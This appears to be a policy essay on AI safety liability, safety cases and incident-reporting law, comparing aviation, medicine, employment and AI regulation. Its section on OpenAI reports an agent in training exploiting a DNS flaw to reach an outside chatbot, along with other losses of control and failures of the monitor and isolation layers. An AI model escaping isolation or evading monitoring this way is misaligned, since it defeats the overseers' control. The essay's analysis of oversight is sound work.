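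There is little evidence on whether Ohio's law has reduced breaches. Courts have had few chances to decide what "reasonably conforms" means, because many breach suits settle or fail before the defence would matter. The idea is popular with legislators, and several states have passed similar laws. To measure the law's effect, researchers would need to compare security spending and breaches in Ohio with those in similar states before and after 2018. Even that would be difficult, because companies fail to notice or report some breaches.

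The defence can also conflict with what lawyers advise after a breach. A company needs records to prove that it followed its programme, but its lawyers may have told investigators not to write a report. A company with good security could therefore weaken its defence by being too cautious about what it puts in writing.

### Two companies

Suppose two AI companies each release an agent that could cause $1 billion of damage, enough to count as a critical harm under SB 3444. Company A publishes a thin protocol on time and does little more. Its agent has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, and a jury would then have a 60% chance of finding the company negligent. Company B spends heavily on safeguards but publishes its protocol a month late. Its agent has a 0.2% chance of causing the disaster, and a jury would then have a 20% chance of finding the company negligent. These figures are invented,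 and neither company is reckless.

With no special protection, Company A expects to pay 1% × 60% × $1 billion, or $6 million. Company B expects to pay $0.4 million.

Adding each kind of protection to the example requires three more assumptions. Company A could never prove that it followed a recognised standard, while Company B could do so three times out of four. A presumption of reasonable care would cut Company A's chance of losing from 60% to 50%. Another $1 million spent on safeguards would cut Company A's risk of disaster from 1% to 0.7%.

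| Protection | Company A expects to pay | Company B expects to pay | What Company A saves by spending $1 million more on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for publishing on time | $0 | $0.4 million | $0 |
| Defence for following a recognised standard | $6 million | $0.1 million | $1.8 million |
| Presumption of care for publishing on time | $5 million | $0.4 million | $1.5 million |
| Publication is only evidence of care | $6 million | $0.4 million | $1.8 million |

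Under every rule except immunity, Company A would spend its next $1 million on safeguards. With immunity, it already owes nothing, so it would do better to pay someone to make sure its next protocol is also on time. This is worse for society, because $1 million of extra safeguards would have prevented $3 million of expected harm.

Company B has already bought the most useful safeguards. If spending another $1 million on safeguards cut its risk only from 0.2% to 0.15%, it would save at most $0.1 million in expected damages, so it would spend its next dollar on paperwork instead. Under immunity or a presumption it would publish on time, and under the defence it would keep better proof that it had followed the standard. If publication were only evidence, neither timely publication nor better proof would save it much.

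Immunity causes a bigger problem the following year. Once Company B publishes on time, it also owes nothing, so its safeguards save it no money in court. If it cut them to Company A's level, the expected harm from its agent would rise from $2 million to $10 million, and the victims would bear all of it. Both companies might still buy safeguards to protect their reputations, but they would no longer have a legal reason to do so.

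What a company must do to qualify for protection matters as much as the kind of protection. Immunity for passing a demanding independent test of safeguards would protect Company B but not Company A, and a defence for publishing a protocol would do the reverse.

The example also assumes that both companies could pay $1 billion. A company that would go bankrupt before paying that much has less reason to prevent the disaster under any of these rules. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, which would also encourage insurers to work out how large the risks are.

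### What protection could achieve

The best argument for protection is that juries are unpredictable. Nobody has settled how many trials a monitor needs before launch, so a company that ran 60 can't know whether a jury will think it should have run 600. It might delay a useful product or spend money on tests chosen to impress jurors. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that the RISE Act would create "predictable standards" and that uncertainty discourages investment in AI for professionals, but gave no figures for the lost investment. A clear standard could still help careful companies if someone competent wrote it and kept it up to date.

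Protection could also bring out information that companies now withhold. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* argued that developers who want protection from lawsuits would have to open up their systems, at least to the professionals who use them. That is a fair description of the RISE Act, since few developers publish all the instructions they give their raters. It would be a weak argument for SB 3444, because Illinois would give up its residents' right to sue in return for documents much like those SB 53 already requires.

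A third argument is that companies would have less reason to hide problems if their safety documents couldn't be used to punish them. Immunity that doesn't cover recklessness would only partly remove that reason, because the most alarming test results would still carry the most legal risk if written down.

Connecticut's 2021 data-security law deals with this more directly by barring punitive damages for a breach if the company followed a written programme based on a recognised standard. Plaintiffs can still recover compensation. In the earlier example of the AI model with a hidden flaw, a rule like this would bring *k*, the multiplier that a written record put on the damages, back to 1, so a candid record would no longer increase the damages. The company would still pay for the harm, so it would have good reason to test the model. The protection does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct,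 so a company that recorded an obvious danger and did nothing about it could still face punitive damages.

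## Whether a well-documented process reduces risk

Connecticut's law rests on the assumption that a company with a recognised written security programme deserves more lenient treatment than one without. Legislators and judges have made similar assumptions about workplace policies, corporate ethics codes and aircraft safety files. Whether rewarding good documentation makes sense depends on whether the process behind it reduces risk.

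### How a procedure becomes proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, explained how company paperwork can come to count as compliance with the law. She called this process legal endogeneity, in which the companies a law regulates end up shaping what it requires.

Her main example was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures that they could point to. As these spread from company to company, people came to expect them of a responsible employer. Lawyers told clients that the procedures would protect them and then made the same argument to judges. Many judges had run or represented large organisations, and they began to treat the existence of a procedure as evidence of fairness, although none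 of the discrimination statutes required one.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, found that as company procedures became more common, federal judges more often relied on them without seriously asking if they worked. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, then studied who won. They sampled 1,024 federal opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999, roughly one in fifty. Trained law students recorded whether the judge had relied on a company procedure in this way. Employers were much more likely to win outright when the judge had done so, even after the researchers allowed for the type of claim, the court and the judge's politics.

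In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". By contrast, in a 1986 case against a Mississippi power company, the judge checked how the employer had applied its rule against hiring relatives, found that it had often ignored the rule for men, and ruled for the woman it had refused to promote.

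The statistics don't prove that deference caused the employers' victories. A judge who had already decided against an employee might cite the company's policy to support the result. The study also covers only disputes that produced a judicial opinion, and most disputes never do. But *Leopold* shows that a judge can give full credit to a procedure that could hardly have worked.

Krieger and colleagues cite research finding that diversity training and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, but that agreements holding federal contractors to hiring goals and timetables increased the numbers of both groups in management.

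AI companies have gone through the early stages of this sequence. Under SB 53, large developers decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, note that new laws increasingly build these documents into reporting requirements. Judges have not yet said how much credit a framework deserves. In the monitor case, a judge could accept that the company had followed its framework without asking whether the framework required enough trials.

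### Cosmetic compliance

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec pointed out that many American laws reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" programme for preventing misconduct. Federal sentencing guidelines, for example, can lower a convicted company's fine for having one. Judges usually assess the programme after something has gone wrong, when it is hard to tell whether it ever worked, and a company that wants the credit without the effort can easily copy the outward signs of a good one.

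Suppose a company could gain $7 million from illegal conduct but expects to pay $10 million in fines for it. It has no financial reason to break the law. If a $1 million compliance programme would cut the expected fine to $4 million without changing anyone's behaviour, the misconduct becomes profitable, because the company can buy the programme, break the law and come out $2 million ahead.

Krawiec thought honest companies would waste money too, because they would need an elaborate programme if their competitors had one. A court might treat its absence harshly, even if the company already prevented misconduct by other means. She thought most managers sincerely wanted to prevent wrongdoing, and she did not claim that the programmes are always a sham. Her evidence was mainly that researchers had found little sign that the programmes reduced misconduct. That is weaker than evidence of no effect,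 because a good programme also uncovers hidden misconduct, which can make a company's record look worse.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. An independent review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached an exposed part of a very hot air duct.

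The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for it with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took place between 2001 and 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

BAE's staff were supposed to list the aircraft's hazards, assess each one and show how the RAF was controlling it. But the Nimrod had been flying for about 30 years, and the people involved widely assumed that it was "safe anyway". Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's finding that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that at the 2004 handover meetings BAE gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job and did not reveal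 how many hazards it had left unresolved. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports.

The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself. It rated one of them, the risk of fire from the hot air duct (hazard H73), "tolerable". In November 2004, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

The safety case listed the danger that probably destroyed Nimrod XV230. It gave false assurance because the list looked complete and the rating made the hazard look dealt with. Anyone who later asked about fire in that part of the aircraft would have found an entry recording that someone had considered it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave calling the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report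 into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

The case is strong evidence that a safety document can hide a danger, but weaker evidence about the effect of lawsuits. Haddon-Cave blamed complacency, pressure to save money and a loss of technical skill, and people did the work badly without the promise of a legal defence. The document did not create the hazard, since the duct and the refuelling equipment were decades old, but Haddon-Cave thought the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

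Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains that he still wanted such documents, but shorter, easier to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment. A pilot or mechanic who had read a short version might have asked why so many hazards were still open.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, offer an explanation for such exercises that doesn't depend on bad faith. They use "safety work" for everything an organisation does to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the prevention of injury itself. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, though it may also prevent injuries.

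A critical blog post, *Smoke Screen Safety*, sets out their four kinds of safety work. In the monitor case, a meeting where executives declare that safety comes first would be social work, which affirms a shared value. A report for a regulator would be demonstrated work. A rule that two managers must approve each launch would be administrative work. Adding a second monitor would be physical work. Only this changes what happens when the agent tries something dangerous, though the meeting, the report or the rule might lead someone to add the monitor.

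In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed safety staff at work and found that they concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work. The staff often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. A likely reason is that a safety officer can finish a report alone but needs a manager's agreement to change how the work is done.

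This study did not count injuries, so it can't show that the paperwork made anyone less safe. It suggests that organisations produce a lot of paperwork even where no law rewards it. Abolishing legal credit for documents would therefore remove only one of the reasons companies write too many. Provan and Rae have also put the problem to regulators. At *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session run by Australia's federal workplace safety regulator, Comcare, the organisers asked what evidence inspectors rely on when they regulate management systems in the hope of making frontline work safer.

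### Evidence from factories and workplaces

Better evidence on that question comes from the United States, where researchers have compared companies' promises and procedures with pollution violations and injuries.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency's policy was to reduce or waive the punitive part of a fine if a company found its own violation, reported it promptly and fixed it. Short and Toffel treated joining this scheme as a promise to self-regulate and looked at whether compliance then improved.

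A plant was more likely to improve if regulators were watching it and its competitors closely. Plants that joined without an explicit threat of penalties also did better than those that joined under threat. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to keep the promise, which weakens the hope that such schemes will reform careless companies.

The study was not an experiment, and well-run plants may both attract more attention and keep more promises, though the researchers used statistical controls to limit this problem. Their results still count against the view that legal credit for self-policing always produces empty gestures. The EPA's scheme gave companies a reason to admit faults, and it seems to have worked best for companies that could expect an inspection.

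David Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) had stronger evidence about inspections. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, they studied California, where the workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random within dangerous industries. Random selection avoids the bias in a simple comparison, which makes inspected companies look dangerous because inspectors usually visit workplaces after accidents or complaints.

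The researchers matched 409 workplaces that the agency had randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, or roughly $350,000 for each employer over five years. They found no sign that the inspections reduced jobs, sales or the companies' chances of survival.

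The study tested inspections, not paperwork, but another study of the same state agency covers both. California requires every employer to have a written injury-prevention programme, look for hazards, investigate accidents and train workers. John Mendeloff and colleagues (2012) at the RAND Corporation examined injury rates after inspectors cited employers for breaking these rules. About 80% of the citations were only for not having an adequate written programme, and injury rates did not noticeably improve after them. When inspectors cited an employer for failing to find and fix hazards, investigate injuries or train people, its injury rate fell by more than 20% over the next two years.

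The employers in the second group may have had more room to improve. But the difference would be expected if a missing document mattered less than missing work, and it suggests that inspectors issued most of their citations under this rule for the less useful complaint.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires audits of AI software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

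The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 18% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.6. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law doesn't require the employer to fix or stop using the tool, whatever the ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites for the required postings. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

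The other 95% may not have broken the law, because the rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or weighs heavily in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company that leaves the final choice to a manager may conclude that the law doesn't apply. An applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes it is exempt or is ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

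Some auditors gave researchers another reason for the missing reports: employers had paid for an audit and then, on legal advice, had not published it. A bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under federal or state discrimination law, while the city's fine for a first violation is at most $500. Later violations cost up to $1,500 each, and each day of use counts separately, so a year of violations could in theory cost over $500,000. That would deter employers if they expected the city to collect it.

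They had little reason to. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had received only two complaints in about two years, and 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

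The law required independent audits that measured something important. But publishing an audit exposed an employer to lawsuits, not publishing one had almost no consequences, and employers had no duty to act on a bad result. An employer that audited its tool, found a ratio of 0.6 and fixed the tool without publishing the result would have reduced discrimination, but outsiders could not have told it apart from an employer that had never checked.

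### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Did someone check the practice itself? | What did they measure? | Could anyone force a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination suits in which judges deferred | No | Whether a policy existed | The judge could, but accepted the policy |
| Nimrod safety case | The independent adviser did not read the reports | Hazards listed and rated | The ministry could, but signed off |
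| Clean Air Act plants under close watch | Yes | Violations | Regulators could fine them |
| Random inspections in California | Yes | Injuries and their cost | Inspectors could order repairs and issue fines |
| New York City's hiring audits | Only when the employer commissioned an audit | Selection rates by sex and ethnic group | The city could fine employers for not auditing, but not for biased results |

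Five cases are a small and uneven sample, and nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. Still, the Nimrod case is a warning against relying on job titles. The project had an independent adviser and an official with the power to refuse, but neither helped because the adviser hadn't read the work and the official believed it was finished.

Measuring harm directly will be harder for AI companies than for factories. A large factory has injuries every year, so its managers can see whether the rate is falling. An AI disaster may never have happened. The nearest substitutes for injury counts are counts of events that come before a disaster, such as escapes from a test environment, alerts that nobody answered and dangerous actions that a monitor missed.

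The laws on AI safety documents differ on outside checks too. Of the two Illinois bills, only SB 315 requires an independent audit.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began moving towards safety cases after the Hugging Face attack. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Aviation safety cases are not always rigorous, as the Nimrod's shows.

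OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases on 18 November as part of the company's wider controls. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to the public. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The reviews therefore come before the decisions they are meant to inform, whereas the Nimrod team wrote its safety case for an aircraft that the RAF had no intention of grounding.

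#### Testing the safeguards

OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. A safety case has to show how likely these layers are to fail together. Suppose a model gets past the isolation in 1% of attempts, and the monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions. If the failures are unrelated, 0.2% of attempts get past both. But if the multi-step tricks that beat the isolation are the same ones the monitor misses, the figure could be as high as 1%. A safety case that simply multiplied the two rates would then be misleading, because it could understate the risk by a factor of five.

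OpenAI tests the isolation directly by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. If a model reaches the internet, the job is stopped automatically and security staff are paged. OpenAI has also published useful response times from an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job.

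OpenAI's central control system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is fast, but in September most of the delay came between the alert and the decision, which a safety case citing only the 35 seconds would leave out. The automatic stop should shorten that delay, and a drill that timed the whole sequence would show by how much.

#### Outside checks and the power to stop

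Two days before the November document, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, interviews with employees and publication. This is much better than having one adviser at a handover meeting, but OpenAI chose the assessors, and no law requires it to keep them if their findings become inconvenient.

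The power to stop a project at OpenAI remains inside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews some decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders could reject the group's recommendations. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

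The company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent had already reached the internet. The halt must have been expensive. Stopping will be harder when a safety case is weak, nothing has gone wrong yet and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing only some of its losses of control. Under the company's disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Letting any employee propose an incident is a good rule, but it would be stronger if an outside assessor could see the proposals the group rejected.

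On this evidence, OpenAI's safety cases meet more of the conditions for success than the Nimrod's did, mainly because the company tests its safeguards and has stopped work when one failed. It is too early to know whether they will reduce risk. OpenAI could easily improve each safety case by stating at the front how many hazards remain open and who agreed to proceed anyway. This would help readers spot a problem like the Nimrod's on the first page, but it would also help a plaintiff's lawyer, which gives the company a reason to leave the number out.

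## Confidential reporting systems and what they give up

If the law kept safety cases out of court, OpenAI could state the number of open hazards at the front of one with less fear that a plaintiff's lawyer would use it. American law already protects some safety reports this way in aviation, medicine, lending and environmental regulation. These protections are meant to make reports more honest, but they also deprive courts of some evidence. Unlike the liability shields, they mostly leave the company responsible for the harm it causes.

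### Pilots and airlines

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and others to report hazards, including their own mistakes. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how pilots distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences, and how the programme achieved nothing in its first year. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead.

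The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. NASA deletes whatever could identify the people involved and returns the slip bearing the reporter's name. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the violation another way, it can still record it, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if:

- the violation wasn't deliberate
- it involved no crime, accident or sign of incompetence
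- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the past five years
- the person reported it to NASA within 10 days.

NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation safety, but it passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. Confidentiality therefore doesn't cover the events most likely to lead to a lawsuit. It also doesn't hide the facts, since investigators can still use radar records and witnesses.

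NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation received 16,000 reports in less than three years, more than twice the rate its designers had expected. One warning led an airport to resurface a runway that was slippery when wet. But the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, said the system had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. A congressman replied that in about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had not asked NASA about a report in time.

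Langhorne Bond, the FAA administrator, wanted to end the waiver of penalties for people who reported aviation incidents to NASA, but in 1979 he only narrowed it. A report now protects only the person who files it, instead of everyone involved in the incident. Pilots' groups had warned that reporting would suffer, but by 2019 NASA was receiving more than 100,000 reports a year. Full immunity evidently wasn't essential to keep people reporting, though nobody can say how many accidents the reports prevented.

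Denmark saw a sharper change after it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers in 2001 and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. According to Peter Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic control company, about 980 reports arrived in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Because Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, this comparison can't separate their effects.

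#### The Lexington ruling

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report problems to a committee of airline, union and FAA representatives. The airline cannot discipline someone because of a report, and the FAA takes no action if the report is its only source. The FAA's *14 CFR Part 193* (2022) restricts what the agency may release from such programmes, because reluctance to share information was hindering them.

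In August 2006 a Comair jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 people. Lawyers for the victims' families asked for the airline's confidential safety reports. Comair refused, warning that without a privilege the reporting programme would "wither and die". It had a precedent in *In re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on Dec. 20, 1995* (Marcus, 1997), which had let an airline withhold such reports unless the plaintiffs could show a special need.

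Judge Karl Forester ruled against Comair in February 2008. According to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), he found that the law protected the reports from release to the general public but not from disclosure to the plaintiffs under a confidentiality order. If that endangered air safety, he said, Comair should ask Congress or the FAA to change the rules. Claims Journal (2008) reported that the FAA had filed a brief supporting the airline.

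In 2013 another federal judge followed him in *Neill v. Colgan Air, Inc. et al*, a case over a crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people. The judge, Skretny (2013), pointed out that Congress had protected cockpit voice recordings but had chosen not to protect these reports.

Airlines kept running these programmes after the 2008 Lexington ruling, and the FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) still advised them on how to do so. Employees may have become more guarded in their reports, but nobody seems to have compared the wording from before and after the ruling. The programmes' survival still suggests that pilots care more about their own jobs and licences than about whether the airline loses a lawsuit. Aviation is therefore good evidence for protecting employees who report and weak evidence for giving the company a privilege.

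### Hospitals

Congress gave hospitals a privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send accounts of errors to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that analyses reports from many hospitals. With narrow exceptions, neither the patient nor a regulator can obtain that material or use it in court. In return, the hospital has to run a system for collecting the reports, but it doesn't have to correct the errors.

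The Act excludes medical records and anything that exists separately from the reporting system. Hospitals and patients have disputed in court what that means, because hospitals also write incident reports to satisfy state law. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court refused to protect information that state law required a hospital to record, though it narrowed that ruling two years later. Florida's Supreme Court sided with a patient's family in 2017, partly because the state constitution gives patients a right to see records of medical errors. In 2024 a federal appeals court read the privilege more broadly, ruling in a case involving BayCare that a document can be privileged even if it also serves purposes outside the reporting system.

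There is little evidence on whether confidential reporting improves safety. In 2019 the inspector general of the federal health department reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of these, 80% said its feedback had helped them prevent harm. That figure reflects the opinions of hospitals that had chosen the service, and does not measure injuries.

An earlier study by the same office suggests that legal fear may not be the main obstacle to reporting. It reviewed harm to Medicare patients in 2008 and found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events, mostly because they hadn't thought of the rest as reportable. The study doesn't measure the new system's effect, because the system had barely started, but a privilege would not have led staff to report incidents they didn't recognise.

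### Lenders and polluters

A lender can test itself for discrimination, for example by sending people of different races to pose as borrowers. Since 1996, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has let the lender withhold the results from regulators and from applicants who sue, but only if it takes corrective action whenever the test shows a probable violation.

The privilege for a lender's tests of its own lending does not cover its loan files or the dates and method of a test, so the other side can still obtain them. Statistical studies of existing loans, the cheapest and most common kind of test, get no protection because anyone with the files could repeat them. A lender also loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence, so it can't publish the good results and hide the bad ones. There is little research on whether the privilege leads lenders to run more tests.

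State legislatures tried something similar for pollution. Oregon passed the first such law in 1993, and more than 20 states followed with laws that made companies' environmental audits privileged, reduced penalties for violations they disclosed, or did both. Companies usually had to correct the problems promptly. The privilege typically did not cover measurements that other laws required, and neighbours could still test the water.

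The Environmental Protection Agency opposed these privileges and pressed some states to narrow them. It preferred the scheme that Short and Toffel studied, which reduced fines without keeping audits secret.

In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures compared manufacturers in states with and without audit laws, and found little sign that the laws led to more auditing. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found no significant long-run improvement in Michigan factories' compliance with hazardous waste rules after an audit. Both comparisons are uncertain because factories choose whether to audit, but they give legislators little reason to expect much from an audit privilege alone.

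### A privilege for hacked companies

After hearing how lawyers kept findings about data breaches off paper, Schwarcz and colleagues proposed a privilege that begins with the breach and doesn't depend on hiring a lawyer. It would cover the investigation, including messages among the company's technical staff. The company could share its report with insurers, auditors and regulators without losing the privilege, so an insurer could demand a full report before paying a claim.

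The privilege would not cover security work done before the breach. Fear of lawsuits had affected that work much less, and hiding it would make it harder to prove that a company had been careless. If the privilege did cover it, companies might also pass routine scans through consultants to keep them secret. Two earlier proposals, one by the law professor Jeff Kosseff and one by the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, would have covered work done before a breach too.

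Schwarcz and colleagues propose adding a rule like the one on later repairs, so that plaintiffs could not use a company's response to a breach as proof that its earlier security was poor. In exchange, the company would have to disclose specified facts. One version would extend federal reporting duties to all severe breaches. Reports would describe the affected systems, the weaknesses the attackers used and the defences in place at the time.

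As the proposal acknowledges, that version still lets the company decide what to collect, and the evidence it doesn't collect disappears. A more ambitious version would require server logs, disk images and other files to be collected automatically, separately from the company's own investigation, and given to the plaintiffs in a lawsuit. Card companies already require something close to this after a theft of payment data, when a certified investigator must establish the facts.

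A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure provides similar but narrower protection. Plaintiffs cannot obtain or use a company's report to the government, or records that it created solely to prepare the report, but they can still get records that it made for other reasons. Schwarcz and colleagues object that such laws assume the company has investigated and recorded the breach properly.

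Troutman Pepper's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* (2019), a law firm's response to the Sedona draft, doubted that a new privilege would reduce uncertainty, since courts would have to work out its limits case by case. It also considered it unfair that a company might show its report to a regulator, keep it from plaintiffs, and then cite the regulator's favourable decision in court. The proposal from Schwarcz and colleagues would need a rule against that, such as the one for lenders.

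### AI incident reports

California and New York require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the two laws define the term in nearly identical words. It covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that causes injury or death
- harm from a catastrophic risk, the kind that safety frameworks must address
- loss of control of a model that causes injury or death
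- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

The terms below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 rewrite of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) |
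|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| First reader | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Later readers | The legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies; the office must consider telling the attorney general |
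| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Use in private lawsuits | No special protection | No special protection |
| Staff who raise concerns | Specific protection for safety staff | None in the Act |

New York's deadline differs from California's in more than length. Its 72 hours can start before the company has reached a conclusion, so the company can't postpone the report by leaving an investigation open. Early accounts are often wrong, and both states let a company file a correction, but a plaintiff could still quote the first version. The reporting forms require only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement", which a cautious lawyer could limit to two bland sentences. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's financial regulator, unlike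 the California agency, has broad power to write further rules, which it could use to require more.

Neither law says whether plaintiffs can obtain a report through discovery or show it to a jury. Both say they leave existing legal rights and remedies intact. If judges reason as Forester did, the exemption from public-records requests will keep reports from journalists but not from an injured person who sues, though a judge could still limit who sees the reports.

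In aviation, NASA withholds the names of pilots who report from the agency that punishes pilots. California and New York instead let the office that receives a company's report pass it to officials who can sue the company. That makes sense for serious incidents, which companies must report and the state may need to stop, but it gives companies no reason to volunteer reports of anything less serious.

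#### Protection for staff

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that it has broken the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to being fired, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

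The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who files a complaint, and tell officers and directors about the complaints every quarter. It does not make those complaints privileged, so a plaintiff might later use them to show that the board knew of a danger.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act barred developers from firing employees who flagged risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The 2026 text has no such provision, though the state's general labour law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial danger to the public.

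SB 53 might not protect the engineer in the monitor case for reporting the 12 misses alone, because a customer's lost records are far from a catastrophe. But if the company's published framework required a second monitor and managers had skipped it, reporting that would be protected, because violating the framework breaks the law.

#### Near misses

The final New York law also leaves out most near misses. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered some events that caused no harm but clearly showed increased danger, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. Under the final text, the deception clause is the main part that applies when nobody has been hurt. Many of the 80 losses of control that California says OpenAI admitted may fall outside both laws.

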